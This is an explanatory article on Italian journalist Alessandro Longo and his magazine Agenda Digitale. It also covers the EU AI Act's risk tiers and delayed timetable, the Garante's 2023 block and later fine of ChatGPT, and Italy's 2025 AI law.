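# Alessandro Longo's Italian journalism on AI policy and the EU AI Act

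## Who is Alessandro Longo, and what is Agenda Digitale?

Alessandro Longo, born in Taranto in 1976, is an Italian journalist who writes about technology and the laws that govern it. Since 2012 he has edited Agenda Digitale, an online magazine also known by its web address, Agendadigitale.eu, in which academics, lawyers, officials and company staff write about digital technology in Italian public life. He also writes for two national newspapers, the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore and the general daily La Repubblica. He covers AI policy decisions in Brussels and Rome as a reporter and publishes other people's opinions of them as an editor.

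Much of this work concerns two EU laws and one Italian authority. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, enforces the GDPR and used it against ChatGPT.

The AI Act has four levels of risk. Scorza and Massimi (2025) illustrate them with everyday cases in *AI Act*, a guide on a schools website. The law bans systems at the top level, such as those that manipulate people in ways that endanger their health or safety. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, may operate only under strict duties. A customer-service chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and almost no special rules apply to a spam filter. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate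 duties. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, some of which the EU has since postponed.

### A career in the technology press

Longo has covered digital subjects for the main Italian papers since 2003, according to *Alessandro Longo*, an undated speaker biography from the International Journalism Festival in Perugia. He is a long-standing weekly contributor to Il Sole 24 Ore and La Repubblica. The biography lists telecommunications first among his subjects, ahead of AI, cybersecurity, privacy and digital public administration. That fits his early work, which includes a 2005 guide to making free or nearly free phone calls over the internet.

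He is a *giornalista professionista*, which is a legal status in Italy. The national Order of Journalists registers *professionisti*, whose only occupation is journalism, separately from *pubblicisti*, who combine it with other work.

Longo was still editing Agenda Digitale in December 2025, when he was listed first on the masthead of Agendadigitale.eu (2025), the twenty-first issue of the magazine's academic journal. He also became editor of Cybersecurity360 in 2018, according to the festival biography, which gives no end date. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the description of Agenda Digitale as the leading magazine in its field is best taken as Longo's own.

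Television and radio programmes often invite him as an expert. They include Tg1 (the main news bulletin of the public broadcaster Rai), the consumer programme *Mi manda Rai3*, the satirical news show *Striscia la notizia* and programmes on several commercial radio stations. In these appearances he explains topics to a general audience rather than to the specialists who read his magazine.

Alessandro Longo shares a surname with Erik Longo, who works in the same field. Erik Longo is a professor of constitutional and public law at the University of Florence and teaches a course on rights and rules for AI, according to *Erik Longo*, his staff profile at CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism.

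### The textbook with Guido Scorza

Mondadori Education, the educational arm of one of Italy's largest publishers, published Longo's book on AI, *Intelligenza artificiale*, in 2020 and a second edition in 2021. According to the festival, several universities have adopted it. Its subtitle translates as "the impact on our lives, rights and freedoms", which suggests that it focuses more on law and social questions than on computer science.

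The book's first edition could not have described the AI Act, which the European Commission did not propose until April 2021. When students were using that edition, the GDPR was the main EU law that applied to AI.

The co-author, Guido Scorza, is a lawyer who has worked on technology, privacy and intellectual property for almost thirty years. He is also on the register of *pubblicisti*. Before joining the Garante, he advised the minister for innovation and ran regulatory affairs for the government's digital transformation team. Parliament elected him to the authority's four-member board in July 2020. He was still a member in August 2025, when he published a guide to the AI Act with Michela Massimi, who worked with him at the authority.

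In that guide, Scorza and Massimi write that being first in the world with a comprehensive AI law is not enough, because the real race is between states and the market and industry, rather than among states. Products can reshape people's lives sooner and more deeply than laws do, and Scorza and Massimi see the AI Act as a bet that public rules will do so first. Although Longo wrote a book with Scorza, the guide is not evidence that he shares this view, since he did not sign it and it came out five years after the book's first edition.

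Longo has also reported on the Garante, where his co-author held a seat. There is no evidence that this connection affected his reporting.

### A magazine inside a consulting group

The publisher of Agenda Digitale is Digital360, a company that grew out of university research and dates from 2012, the year Longo became editor. Its founder, Andrea Rangone, told Borsa Italiana (2017), the company that runs the Milan stock exchange, that Digital360 acted as an intermediary between businesses and public bodies that wanted to modernise and the specialist suppliers who could sell them the means to do so. He called the system that connected them a "MatchMaking Platform" with four pillars. The first was content, a set of specialist online titles that explain new technology to companies and public administrations, followed by events, services and consulting. Turnover had grown from €1.3 million to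 €12.8 million in five years, partly through acquisitions.

The company later divided the business into two units. Digital360 (2021) described the first, Demand Generation, as helping technology firms with communication, storytelling, events and finding business opportunities. The second, Advisory & Coaching, serves companies and public bodies that are going digital. In its press kit, Digital360 (2023) listed the same two units and reported average growth of 44% a year since the group's foundation, with organic growth (growth without acquisitions) of 20% a year.

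These figures are for the whole group, but they show what sort of business pays for the magazine. This matters for its coverage of AI law because Digital360's customers can easily have duties under the AI Act. Most of those duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their professional work. A software house that pays Digital360 for marketing may be a provider, and a hospital or ministry that pays it for advice may be a deployer.

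It is less clear how this would influence the magazine, if it does at all. Suppliers may prefer light rules, while a consulting arm profits from complicated ones. It would most likely affect the choice of subjects, with more articles on how to comply with a law than on whether the law should exist, though this is a guess based on the business model rather than the articles themselves.

The magazine's publisher markets technology, but there is some evidence that it doesn't print only good news about it. One regular columnist is Marco Calamari, an engineer and privacy consultant who founded the Winston Smith Project, a privacy campaign. His author page, Agendadigitale.eu's *Marco Calamari*, lists recent critical headlines, including one on debts and financial miracles passed off as progress, one on the fairy tales that keep the AI bubble from bursting, and one on how cuddly toys with AI have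 finally turned childhood into a data mine.

### Who writes, and in what form

Agenda Digitale publishes daily on its website, with a daily newsletter and a selection of the week's best on Saturdays. It also publishes a journal, *I Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu*, which appears every four months and is free to read.

The December 2025 issue gives a fair idea of who writes for the journal. Nearly all of its twenty-one articles are by academics, from full professors to doctoral students. Two are by Andrea Laudadio, who runs staff training and development at the telephone company TIM. Seven make up a section on digital law, and six of those are by authors at Roma Tre university, one of whom, Teresa Balduzzi, also works at the national cybersecurity agency. Practising lawyers and officials are more common among the journal's nearly fifty referees. Five referees are from Agcom, the communications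 regulator, and one, Giuseppe D'Acquisto, is from the Garante.

An author first agrees on a subject and length with the magazine, then sends a short abstract. The finished text is 6,000 to 20,000 characters long (very roughly 900 to 3,000 words) and includes academic references. The magazine also invites authors to take its earlier articles into account and cite the relevant ones.

Experts write Agenda Digitale's articles themselves, whereas a newspaper reporter would quote them. *Ai Act, cosa slitta e cosa cambia davvero per aziende e startup* (2026), an Il Sole 24 Ore piece on the postponed duties, quotes Giulio Coraggio, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, as saying that the calendar has changed but the responsibilities have not. Agenda Digitale's readers get an expert's whole argument rather than a single quote, but without a reporter who might have asked a second lawyer for an opposing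 view.

Disagreement appears when an author argues against an opposing camp. The sharpest case in the December 2025 issue is the opening article, in which Riccardo Manzotti, a professor of theoretical philosophy at IULM University in Milan, asks whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can think. None of the issue's twenty-one titles mentions the AI Act, and the closest to a dispute over law is Balduzzi's article on whether the GDPR is obsolete or far-sighted in an age of big data and AI.

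Manzotti argues against computer scientists who hold that an LLM only guesses the next word, and calls them "next-tokenists". Their best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues and compares a language model to a bird that repeats speech without understanding it. Manzotti's first complaint is that they keep changing what counts as intelligence. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges in a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was not real intelligence. When GPT-4.5 later did far better, sceptics dismissed the test again.

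Manzotti's central argument is that sceptics make an unfair comparison. They compare the basic mechanism of an LLM, the calculation of probabilities, with the whole behaviour of a human being. By the same reasoning, one could compare a single neuron with the whole behaviour of an LLM and conclude that people are less intelligent, since a neuron cannot talk. A fair comparison would match mechanism with mechanism or behaviour with behaviour, and he thinks LLMs compare well with humans on behaviour, although they have no body. For him, thinking is a way of describing what a system can do, not an extra ingredient hidden among the neurons.

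The point about comparison is good, but a sceptic can accept it and still deny that identical answers prove identical understanding. Manzotti's reply is mostly to define thought by its results.

He is on weaker ground with the technology. He reproduces the formula at the heart of modern language models, known as attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

He wrongly describes V (values) as a portion of the training text, and Q (queries) and K (keys) as matrices that training adjusts until they can regenerate it. The model computes all three from the text it is processing, using separate weights that are adjusted in training. The match between queries and keys determines how much of each value goes into the output. His philosophical argument doesn't depend on the formula, so the mistake doesn't undermine it. Still, the format carries this risk, because an expert writing at length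 will eventually stray outside his field.

### What the editor answers for

The masthead lists Longo as *direttore responsabile*, a position Italian press law requires at every registered periodical. Agenda Digitale is registered with the Milan court. Under the criminal code, an editor in this position who fails to exercise the control needed to prevent an offence in print, such as defamation, can be personally liable.

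People other than Longo are largely responsible for the journal's academic quality. Its scientific directors are Paolo Ferri, who teaches educational technology at Milano-Bicocca, and Mario Morcellini, an emeritus sociologist of communication at La Sapienza in Rome. Luca Gastaldi of the Politecnico di Milano coordinates the referees. Longo was already the responsible editor of an earlier issue, Agendadigitale.eu's *I Quaderni di AgendaDigitale*, with Ferri and Morcellini as executive editors.

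Longo is therefore responsible for Manzotti's article, Calamari's columns and anything a lawyer or an official writes about the AI Act in his magazine, but he doesn't have to agree with them. Only the articles he signs himself can show his own views.

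## How has Longo covered the EU AI Act?

No article on the AI Act with Longo's byline has been found. It is therefore unknown whether he sees the law as a burden on European firms, a protection for the public or both, and whether his view has changed. He may well have written about it in his weekly newspaper work, but unsigned pieces can't establish what he thinks. The available sources do show what there was to report at each stage of the law, and the debate it started in the Italian press.

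### How the law sorts AI systems

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, a dossier the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, prepared for its members. According to its opening recital, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the Act is meant to protect people against the harmful effects of AI and to promote innovation. It also guarantees that AI products and services can move freely across borders, which stops member states from adding restrictions unless the Act allows them. A company that meets the requirements in Italy should therefore not face a different AI law in each of the other 26 countries.

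The high-risk category creates most of the work for companies. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to inspect, such as a lift or a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. The European Commission gives the example of exam scoring, which can decide a person's access to education and later career.

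A system used in one of the listed areas can still fall outside the category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, and does not profile people.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which for most Annex III systems is an internal check rather than an inspection by an outside body. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and watch how it performs.

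### From Parliament's position to the final vote

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. La Voce di New York's *Via libera Pe a regolamento per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency ANSA, opened by announcing that Parliament had approved the world's first rules of this kind. The announcement was premature because, as the report later explained, the vote only opened negotiations with the member states and the Commission, which were due to start that evening.

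Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time biometric recognition in public places, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a police list. It rejected an amendment from the centre-right European People's Party that would have allowed exceptions, but negotiators later restored them. Under the final law, police may use the technology for a few purposes, including searching for abducted people and preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

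The other big dispute was over general-purpose AI models. The Commission had drafted its proposal before ChatGPT existed and had built it around specific uses, an approach that suits a CV scanner better than a model with many uses. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules and favoured industry self-regulation. Luca Carabetta (2023), writing in the policy news outlet The Watcher Post, counted their stance among the reasons approval had been far from certain.

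The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for these models. Every provider must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

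The European Commission presented the deal as good for both business and rights. In the Commission's *La Commissione accoglie con favore l'accordo politico sulla legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI promised enormous benefits for the economy and society if people used it wisely and widely.

Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Its press release, European Parliament (2024), listed the banned uses near the top. Companies may not scrape faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, or use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics. Emotion recognition is illegal at work and in schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The law therefore treats a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep differently from one that scores a call-centre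 worker's mood.

### The dates, and how they moved

Almost nothing in the Act applied when it entered into force in August 2024. The bans applied first, and most other duties were due within two years. In 2026 the EU changed the timetable for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the original list of prohibited uses | February 2025 | unchanged |
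| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The case for delay was partly practical. The European Commission's *Proposta Digital Omnibus Commissione UE 20 novembre 2025* (2025) described a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with companies and other interested parties, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. These revealed problems that could prevent the rules from taking effect properly. One was the lack of technical standards. The Act requires providers to make their systems accurate and robust, but the European standards bodies had not finished the standards that are supposed to specify how to measure these qualities.

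The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start when the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the duty. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and in May 2026 they agreed to make those the fixed start dates. Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, about a month before the Annex III duties would have started.

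The negotiators also widened the law. In the European Parliament's *Semplificazione dell'attuazione di regole armonizzate sull'intelligenza artificiale (Omnibus digitale sull'IA)* (2026), the proposal's title covers amendments to the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation rules. The final text, the Council of the EU's *Regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio che modifica i regolamenti* (2026), also amends the machinery regulation, which is important for Italy because it exports so many machines.

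Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy at the University of Brighton, points out in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE, that the Omnibus adds restrictions as well as deregulating. The new restrictions cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Smaller organisations get simpler obligations.

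Just before the August 2026 deadline, Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the following Sunday was supposed to have been the "big bang" of European AI, when the high-risk duties would start. Under the Act, that date applied to the high-risk systems in Annex III, whose deadline was postponed by sixteen months. The duties for AI in regulated products were not due until August 2027 and were postponed by twelve months. The paper also reported that transparency and supervision duties would begin on 2 August as planned, with fines for breaches. For providers of general-purpose models, the duties had already applied for a year, and 2 August was when the Commission could start enforcing them.

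One of the transparency duties concerns newspapers. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An Italian *direttore responsabile*, the position Longo holds at Agenda Digitale, is an obvious candidate to hold that responsibility, but a human must still review the text.

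### Does the Act hold European firms back?

Italian criticism of the Act in the summer of 2026 was mostly about competitiveness. Il Sole 24 Ore's *L'Europa, le regole e la corsa frenata all'innovazione tech* (2026) criticised the law for following a logic of managing risk rather than creating value. That description is fair, but it also fits the rules on lifts and medicines, which nobody expects to create an industry. The criticism is incomplete without the further claim that the Act's duties stop useful products from reaching the market or make European ones worse.

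Stefano Epifani, president of the Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale, which studies technology and sustainability, takes a more moderate line. In an interview with Feleppa (2026), *AI Act, Epifani*, he approved of the protections on transparency and high-risk systems, but argued that Brussels produces too many rules and too little investment, and that the real problem is Europe's industrial gap with the United States and China.

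These are separate problems, and the Omnibus addresses only the first, because postponing paperwork does not build data centres or fund start-ups. The high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, so they cannot have done much to cause the gap. At most, companies may have held back products or spent money on lawyers in anticipation. Any estimate of what these duties cost European firms is still a forecast.

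The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, so an American firm that sells hiring software in Milan has the same duties as an Italian one. This is a good reply to the claim that the Act handicaps Europe in particular. The critics' best answer is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a large American company can spread it over worldwide sales, while an Italian start-up that sells only in Europe cannot. This supports lighter procedures for small firms, which the Omnibus provides, more than it supports a delay that benefits large and small firms alike.

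The strongest argument against the delay is that, as well as giving companies time to prepare, it lets them sell more high-risk systems that may never have to meet the Act's requirements. In general, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must eventually comply either way.

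Job applicants in Italy, for example, can already invoke the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. The AI Act's duty to check training data for bias was due to apply to new hiring systems from August 2026, but now starts in December 2027. An employer that buys its software before then may be able to keep using it unchanged.

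## How has Longo covered Italy's own decisions on AI?

The only signed article by Longo on AI in Italy found so far is *Timori tecnologici*, which the weekly magazine L'Espresso published on 8 May 2026. In it, he discusses public fear of the technology and complains that politics is missing from the subject. He doesn't mention the Garante's order against ChatGPT, the Italian AI law or the government's AI strategy, so his opinion of them is unknown.

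### The order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to temporarily stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023) reported the Garante's grounds for the block the next day. OpenAI did not properly inform the people whose data it collected, and it had no legal basis for gathering personal data on a huge scale to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which the Garante treated as inaccurate processing of their data. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but it had no system for checking users' ages. The company had twenty days to respond or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual turnover.

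That news report has no byline, and according to a note at the top, the English version is a ChatGPT translation. It wrongly names Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as the head of OpenAI.

The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the board had a month to confirm it, according to Il Foglio (2023). Guido Scorza, who wrote the AI textbook with Longo, was a member of the board. The newspaper also pointed out that a privacy authority that insists on reliable age checks may end up encouraging more surveillance of users. When the Garante lifted a block on TikTok in 2021, it wrote that the company would consider using AI to identify children under 13, and such a system works by monitoring how people behave online.

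### How ChatGPT came back

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board on 5 April. Over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to withdraw its order, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The board agreed to suspend the order if, by 30 April, OpenAI met the conditions published in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023).

The most important condition concerned the legal basis for training. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of a few grounds, such as consent or the need to carry out a contract. OpenAI had relied on its contract with users. The Garante told it to stop doing so, presumably because a chatbot can answer a question without being trained on it. OpenAI could instead choose consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking first, provided that its interest outweighs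 the effect on the people concerned and they can object.

OpenAI also had to let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, ask the company to correct false statements about them. If correction was technically impossible, it had to delete the data. The Garante had reason to allow for that possibility, because what a language model learns in training is spread across billions of numerical values, not stored in separate records about people that an engineer can edit.

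To protect children, OpenAI first had to make new users declare that they were adults before registering, and make existing users pass a similar check when they returned. A child could pass either check by lying, so OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for real age verification and until 30 September to put it in place. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a conference paper about the episode.

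### Was the block justified?

Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the block excessive. Neowin's *Italian deputy prime minister calls ChatGPT block excessive* reports that he said he opposed censorship and compared Italians who needed a VPN (software that can hide a user's location) to people in China. The comparison is poor, because the Garante objected to how OpenAI handled personal data rather than to the opinions ChatGPT expressed, and it let the service return when the company made changes. But Salvini was right that a block gives limited protection if users can avoid it with a VPN.

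The legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, raised more serious concerns about the order's effectiveness and proportionality, and the lack of coordination in Europe. Italy was the first Western country to block the chatbot, although the GDPR applied in every other EU country.

A contributor to Univrmagazine, the University of Verona's magazine, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the Garante had simply applied the GDPR on specific, well-reasoned grounds and that the puzzle was why other countries had not followed.

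This argument defends the investigation well, but the block less well. A breach of the GDPR justifies an authority in demanding changes, but not necessarily in stopping a service before the company has had a chance to reply. The Garante justified the block as urgent, and the results partly support that, since OpenAI was negotiating within a week. According to Razzante in *Il Garante*, the authority noted in its annual report for 2023 that ChatGPT had reopened with more transparency and more rights for users. Nobody can know whether a warning with the same deadline would have achieved as much.

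### The fine and the later cases

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. *Italian data protection authority said that ChatGPT violated EU privacy laws* (Paganini, 2024) reported that the Garante formally notified OpenAI of alleged GDPR breaches in January 2024. According to Garante Privacy (2024), the authority reached its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign.

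The grounds were largely those of the original order. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open with users and had no way of verifying their age. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGpt* (2024) also listed the company's failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data leak. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened its investigation on its own initiative after reading about that leak in the press.

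OpenAI called the Garante's fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. Italian courts can reduce or annul such fines.

The case is unlikely to recur in the same form. In March 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU, so each national authority could act against it. It later set up its European base in Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. The Garante therefore sent its file to the Irish authority, which became responsible for any further investigation, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). This partly addresses the complaint about coordination, but it also gives Italy less power over the company.

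The Garante has also acted against other AI services. In February 2023, before the ChatGPT order, it blocked Replika, a virtual friend chatbot, and in 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. Scorza was the rapporteur in the decision published by Garante Privacy, which means he presented the case to the board. He also defended the block in an article on the risks to minors and another that called Replika the "chatbot of horrors". In January 2025 the Garante issued an urgent order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

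In November 2023 it also began surveying public and private websites to find out whether they protected personal data against web scraping, the automated copying of pages that AI companies use to build training sets.

### The strategy and the Italian AI law

While the Garante was applying existing EU law, the government was drafting an Italian law on AI. Alessio Butti, the under-secretary in charge of digital policy, told Astorri (2025), in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that this work started before the EU institutions began final negotiations on the AI Act. The government appointed a committee of academics to prepare a national strategy, and much of their work went into the bill. The resulting strategy, for 2024 to 2026, was still recent when The Global Legal Post's *Artificial Intelligence Law Guide* (2024) came out in October 2024. The law makes the prime minister's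 office responsible for future versions of the strategy.

The cabinet approved the bill in April 2024, and it then needed three readings in Parliament. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions, and the law took effect on 10 October. Fotina, not Longo, wrote the Il Sole 24 Ore report *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*, which called the bill's passage through Parliament tortuous.

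The first article of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) requires courts and officials to interpret and apply the law in line with the EU AI Act. The law adds rules for particular areas, including healthcare, work, justice, public administration and copyright. For example, DLA Piper's *The Italian bill on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explained that the 2024 bill always reserved decisions about legal interpretation for a judge.

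McDermott's *Italy becomes the first in Europe to set national AI rules* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, told companies that the law creates no new compliance obligations beyond those in the AI Act. This is less accurate for hospitals and employers than for software developers. Fotina reported that AI may be used in healthcare and at work only with adequate information, so patients and workers must be told about its use.

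The clearest addition is a new crime. Anyone who causes harm by spreading images or voices falsified with AI faces up to five years in prison, according to Alfieri's *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*. Alberto Barachini, the under-secretary for information and publishing, told the Italian news agency AGI (2025) that the offence was innovative even by world standards and that recent events had shown the need for it.

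### Who enforces it, and with what money

The national cybersecurity agency and the Agency for Digital Italy, which oversees technology in public administration, share responsibility for AI in Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore noted that the Bank of Italy and the stock market and insurance regulators keep their existing powers. The Garante isn't one of the two AI authorities, but it continues to enforce the GDPR.

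This choice matters because both agencies answer to the prime minister's office. In 2023 a deputy prime minister attacked the ChatGPT block but could not stop it, because the Garante is independent. An agency under the government might find it harder to take a similar step against a popular product or a ministry that uses AI badly. But the two agencies have technical staff and already work with the public bodies that will use these systems.

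The law provides up to €1 billion for investment in companies. Butti wanted it to help create an Italian AI champion and was also considering a guarantee fund. The opposition Democratic Party, in Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), complained that the bill lacked resources and did too little to protect workers and sensitive data. The two positions are compatible because the €1 billion is for buying shares in firms, which may help start-ups grow but doesn't pay for retraining workers or inspecting workplaces.

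Butti argued more broadly that companies need clear limits before they can invest with confidence. He told Da Rold (2025), in *Butti*, that he found it amusing when critics saw only red tape, because such a powerful technology brought enormous risks as well as potential. Clear limits do help business, but much of this law leaves them to later decrees. Its official title, in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), refers to "delegations", by which Parliament authorises the government to write the detailed rules. Until the government issues those decrees, companies will have a clearer idea of the law's principles than of their own duties.

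### What Longo wrote in L'Espresso

Longo's article appeared seven months after the law took effect. It begins with a young Texan who threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Borrowing a line from "Il bombarolo", Fabrizio De André's song about a bomber, Longo describes the attacker's fears as almost entirely right and says that experts, politicians and whole communities increasingly share them. His main examples are towns that oppose data centres because of their demand for water and energy. Maine's legislature voted to suspend construction for a year, but the governor blocked the measure because of the promised economic benefits.

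Longo then says that the bigger problem in Italy is probably that people and companies use AI too little. He places the country at the bottom of European rankings, citing the national statistics office without giving figures. Stefano Da Empoli, an economist who heads the research institute I-Com, tells him that it is right to stop AI from impoverishing people, but that countries that reject it out of fear or ignorance will lose out anyway. Longo adds that an economy that is bad at using technology has less work and lower pay.

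Longo is arguing for adoption here, but he doesn't dismiss people's fears. He reports job cuts at Meta and signs that young workers in the United States and Britain are finding fewer openings. He then writes that public debate is missing, along with any chance for the people affected to have a say: "A mancare è la politica, insomma" ("What's missing, in short, is politics").

Longo partly blames Donald Trump, whose "bulldozer" approach he says also influences other governments. He connects it with the European Commission's talks with Washington on softening the effects of EU digital market rules, which are separate from the AI Act.

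The idea behind the headline comes from Oreste Pollicino, one of the two scholars who questioned the ChatGPT block in 2023. He tells Longo that people fear the way power is reorganising itself through technology, rather than the technology itself. Longo's example, from the previous month, is Mythos, a model built by the American AI company Anthropic that could find thousands of security flaws in software. Anthropic had given access to about fifty large companies and to the American and British governments, but not yet to Europe. Longo concludes that Europeans risk losing control of their future if they can't compete.

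Longo names no Italian minister or party when he complains that politics is missing, so the complaint may not be aimed at the Italian government. It also needs some explanation, because Italy's Parliament had recently spent more than a year on an AI law. He could reasonably argue that three readings in Parliament gave little voice to workers who fear for their jobs, or that a law made mostly of principles and future decrees leaves the hard choices open, but he makes neither argument.

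Longo reports a remedy from Giovanni Boccia Artieri, a sociologist at the University of Urbino, who wants audits of AI systems, labour policies that protect people during the transition, and lasting investment in teaching them to think critically about technology. Longo writes that all the experts in the field have known this formula for years and that the hard part is carrying it out. The four experts quoted in the article don't disagree with one another, though Da Empoli and Boccia Artieri might well have if Longo had asked how much an Italian firm should spend on audits before it is allowed to use AI.
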